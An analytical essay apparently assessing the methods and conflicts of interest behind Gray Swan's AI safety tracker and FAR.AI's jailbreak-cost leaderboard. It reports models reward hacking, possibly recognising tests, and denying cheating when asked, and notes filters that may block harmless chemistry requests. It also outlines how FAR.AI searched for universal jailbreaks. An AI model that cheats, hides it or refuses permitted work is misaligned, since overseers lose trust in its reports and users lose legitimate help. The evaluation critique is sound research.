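Gray Swan sells to companies that it ranks. Its website offers developers private red teaming before they release a model, and shows the logos of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic under the words "Trusted by". When it raised $40 million, Gray Swan said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. This business would probably disqualify it as an embedded evaluator under the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, though the letter doesn't cover rankings.

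According to the press release in IT Business Net, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control over them and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. No developer therefore pays for a particular public result. But the company's money presumably includes what developers pay for private tests, so a developer that disliked its ranking could still buy those tests from another company.

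The results don't suggest that Gray Swan simply favoured its customers. Google DeepMind is on the list of logos, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash came last. Nvidia is a partner, and InternetUA reports that Nvidia's open-weight models were among the worst for reward hacking. But developers that buy private tests may be able to correct the kinds of behaviour Gray Swan looks for. Their models would then deserve better scores on these scenarios, but might not behave better elsewhere.

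Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, which ranks OpenAI's model first, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety committee the following month. If he still has a role at both companies, he oversees safety at OpenAI while having an interest in the company that ranks its model. Anyone relying on the ranking should check whether he is still on the board and whether he has any say in the tracker. The tie could affect the order of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which are only a few points apart.

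The changelog entry for December 2, the day after the launch, includes "Meta credit on Reward Hacking". The credit could mean that Meta wrote scenarios, supplied software or paid for something, each of which would have a different effect. If Meta's staff wrote some of the scenarios, its models could have an advantage on them. No Meta model is in the top seven, so any such advantage hasn't affected the leading places.

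The same entry lists a result for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", apparently Nvidia's model as adapted by Gray Swan. The ordinary Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded. If the adapted version does much better on Gray Swan's own prompt injection benchmark, the tracker will also serve as advertising for Gray Swan's work. Gray Swan knows the test items and has a large collection of similar attacks to train on. The adapted model may be safer, but an evaluator shouldn't rank its own entry against other people's. It could list the entry separately and ask another organisation to test it.

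### Private items and uneven coverage

Because Gray Swan keeps its test items private, nobody outside the company can check whether some of the 25 scenarios lack a clear right answer, or whether they resemble one developer's internal tests. A trusted third party with access to the items could check both.

The promise to "publish every result" is good, but it doesn't mean that every model is tested on every benchmark. The front page lists 54 models for the chemical and biological benchmarks and 20 for reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. Timing is unlikely to explain that difference, since the tracker dates the two models one day apart. Favouritism towards OpenAI doesn't explain it well either, because GPT-6.2 Sol has the same developer and date as Astra but only nine results.

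The gaps would distort an overall average, though not a ranking on a single benchmark. With 17 benchmarks and 78 models, there are 1,326 possible results. Gray Swan could make its promise easy to check by publishing a grid that marks each result as finished, planned, not applicable or withheld.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A headline comparing Google with OpenAI could therefore accurately give the gap as 62 points or about 7, depending on the versions chosen.

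The press release and the tracker also differ slightly. The release gives cheating rates of 0.7% to 9.5% for five leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the lowest rate on the tracker is 0.8%, and a model at 9.5% would rank behind Gemini 4 Neon. The release names GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two sets of figures may cover different versions or come from different dates. If Gray Swan revised any scores before launch, the changelog would be the right place to record the changes.

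### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in enough detail to check most of it.

They collected 67 techniques, mainly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose the other 500. They first tested each attack on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half of a domain's eight requests, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on all 72. To count as universal, an attack had to work on at least 75% of the 72.

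| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The headline cost is what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A more elaborate measure estimates what an attacker would pay to find and confirm just one:

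cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the second measure gives $206. Both measures rank the four models in the same order.

Both figures also depend on what the developer charges. If SpaceXAI doubled its prices, Grok 4.5 would look twice as secure, with no change to its safeguards. An attacker's budget would run out sooner, so this is a reasonable way to measure cost but a poor way to compare defences. The effect on the published order seems small. The figures imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on the one against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost per universal jailbreak differs mainly because Grok had 3.5 times as many of them.

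### When no attack works

If a search finds nothing, it can't give an average cost of finding a working combination, so Timm and colleagues report a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. A random search would then need to test more than 330 combinations on average to find one that works. Multiplying 330 by the cost of testing each combination gives the lower bound.

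The published bound is hard to reconcile with this reasoning. It is $14,200 for both models in every domain, although the cost per attempt should vary. It is also the same whether an attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests or runs the full test of 103 requests on every candidate. Under the report's formula, screening should cut the bound roughly thirteenfold when almost no candidates pass the screen. If $14,200 is right without screening, the bound with screening would be about $1,100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank above the other two models, but the spread would be closer to twentyfold than to the "over a hundredfold" that FAR.AI reports.

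The safest reading is that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model and can't rank one above the other. The bound applies only to a random search with this toolkit, so someone with a different method might find a jailbreak for much less.

### Whether the effort was equal

All four models faced the same 1,500 attacks, so the main comparison is even in the most important respect. The other differences are mostly small or work against the two leaders, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues ran these two with medium reasoning in the first stage and the other two with high reasoning. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to break, so the leaders had a slight disadvantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower limit on answer length, but this may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of its answers.

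The requests don't seem to fit one developer's policy either. A model from DeepSeek, which isn't in the ranking, wrote most of them. When FAR.AI asked the four models whether each of the 360 requests was harmful, the models almost always agreed. But experts disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, which could have legitimate uses.

Leaving out adaptive attacks probably helped the leading models more than the others. Timm and colleagues omitted these attacks because of their cost, but note that they can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about Fable 5 and Sol, the two models it did not break. But adaptive attacks would reverse the order only if they made one of these two cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already fails against fixed attacks.

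FAR.AI also turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it describes as a floor built from defences that developers already use. Such a standard could favour the developers whose defences it copies. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and Developer A's model blocks the first six while Developer B's blocks the last six. If the standard covers only the first six, A's model would pass on all of them and B's would fail on four, although each model blocks six of the ten.

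That probably didn't happen here, because FAR.AI took most of its attacks from public forums, code and research rather than basing them on Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters. But models would still earn no credit under the standard for stopping an attack outside its list. The standard works well as a minimum requirement but less well for ranking the models that pass.

More seriously, FAR.AI reports no test of harmless requests. Without any jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's outer filters blocked 100% of the harmful requests in every domain before the model could answer. Outside biology, Gemini 3.1 Pro's filters blocked almost none, so it relied on the model's own refusals. Fable 5's filters may be very accurate, or they may also block many harmless requests from chemistry students. Both would score the same on the leaderboard, so it favours developers with broad filters.

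### FAR.AI's judge and disclosures

FAR.AI used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to rate each answer in three ways, and counted a success only if all three ratings were high enough. Using a judge from the same family as one of the ranked models is a weakness, but Timm and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 600 answers and published its error rates by model.

| Model in the check | Safe answers that the judge marked as successes | Real successes that it missed |
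|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | none to find |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | none to find |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 | 21 of 85 |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 | 37 of 161 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both the check and the main ranking, because the other three developers had released newer models. The sample also contained no confirmed successes against Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so it can't show how often the judge misses successes against those models.

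In the check, people first marked five of GPT-5.5's answers as successful jailbreaks, and the judge had missed all five. Reviewers who didn't know either verdict then rechecked every disagreement and decided that none of the five was a success. For Gemini and Grok, they reversed 11 of 69 such labels. This difference may be innocent, because when real successes are very rare, most answers marked as successes will be mistakes. But rechecking only the disagreements tends to make a judge look better, since nobody rechecks answers that the judge and the first labeller both got wrong. Even if all five had been successes, they would suggest an average success rate near 5%.

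The judge's misses matter more because an attack must score 75% to count as universal. In biology the judge missed 20 of 60 real successes, so an attack that worked every time would be expected to score only about 67% and fall short. These misses could help explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. Filters are probably the larger reason, since they blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests on every model. Ten of the expert's attacks did pass the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the judge must miss less when an attack works very well.

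For the other questions, the report leaves these gaps:

| Question | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Possible effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | FAR.AI is a nonprofit; two outside companies arranged the expert reviews | Funders, and any contracts with the four developers | Favours funders or clients, if there are any among the four |
| Versions | Model names, reasoning levels, weeks of testing | Full identifiers, and any filter changes between the weeks | Slightly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI tested two weeks before the others |
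| Publication | Developers saw the full report first, to correct facts and improve security | How long each had, and what changed as a result | Favours a developer that won a correction |
| Advance plan | Tests of how sensitive the costs are to the chosen settings | Any plan with a date before testing | Either way |

FAR.AI has helped developers improve safeguards by testing their models before and after release. Developers that worked with it earlier may have learned to stop the techniques it tends to use. The report doesn't name those developers, so it is unknown whether any of the four had this advantage or how large it was. The missing plan is less worrying than usual because Timm and colleagues got the same order each time they varied the thresholds and assumptions behind the costs.

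### Where the two rankings overlap

No model version has a published score in both FAR.AI's main table and the front-page results of Gray Swan's tracker, so only developers can be compared. For chemical misuse, Gray Swan gives a 1.4% chance of a break within one attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI similarly found OpenAI's older model harder to break than Google's. For biological misuse, Gray Swan's figures are 2.9% and 6.2%, while FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for either developer's model.

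This gives only modest support for ranking OpenAI's safeguards above Google's, because the tests used different attacks and measured different things. The evidence on reward hacking doesn't add to that support, because deleting another team's file is a different fault from explaining how to make a weapon.

A third ranking does include a model version that FAR.AI tested. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25 in July, the lowest among the latest flagship models, and Claude Sonnet 5 the highest at 93.08. Grok 4.3 also did poorly in FAR.AI's tests, which found many universal jailbreaks for it. But F5's scores can change a lot between editions. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* shows Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B falling from 92.37 to 77.58. Because the model is open-weight, the drop most likely came from a change in the test or in how F5 ran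 it. Small gaps are hard to take seriously on a leaderboard where a score can fall by about 15 points with no new model, but the gap between Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 is about 77 points.

### How much bias would reverse the order

In the reward-hacking test, each of the 25 scenarios contributes up to 4 percentage points to a model's score. One way to judge the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and another model is to suppose that Gray Swan left out some scenarios in which Astra would always cheat and the other model never would. The table shows how many such scenarios would put Astra behind.

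| Model | Cheating rate | Gap to GPT-6.2 Astra | Omitted scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 3.3 points | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 7.2 points | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 17.8 points | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 50.1 points | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 62.0 points | 16 |

A single scenario could reverse the result in the first row, and someone could have good reasons to leave out one scenario. Leaving out 16 that all favoured the same model would be hard to do by accident. Chance can't explain the largest gap, 62 points, either. Its margin of error would be about 19 points even if repeated runs of each scenario always gave the same result and so added no information.

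Judge error would also have to be extreme to explain the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. If both models really cheated in 30% of runs, the judge would have to miss at least 97% of Astra's cheating and wrongly mark at least 47% of Flash's honest runs as cheating to produce the published scores. *MultiBreak* found errors that large, but they came from two different judges. But a false positive rate about 3 percentage points higher on Claude than on GPT could create the whole gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra.

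The same arithmetic applies to the chemical misuse scores. FAR.AI's judge wrongly marked 4.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's safe answers as unsafe, and 2.0% of GPT-5.5's. Those rates are based on only six mistakes, but if they were accurate, they would create a gap of about 2.6 points between two equally safe models. Gray Swan's gap between Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra is 4.3 points. Gray Swan may use a better judge, and publishing that judge's error rates for each model would show how much of the gap is real.

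Test recognition is harder to rule out. If Astra cheated as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash except when it recognised a test, it would have to recognise about 99% of the runs as tests to score 0.8%. That is a high rate, but Gray Swan's scenarios could all share some feature that marks them as tests. Checking Astra's behaviour in real use, or in another evaluator's scenarios, would help settle this.

Results on other tasks are a reason for caution about the 0.8% rate. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one programming test. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions had been looked up rather than worked out. Constantin reports that all five models in the UK's cybersecurity tests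 cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Those were older models, so the newer ones may well have improved. But a low rate on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios can't be assumed to carry over to programming or hacking, where the same developers' models often cheated only months earlier.
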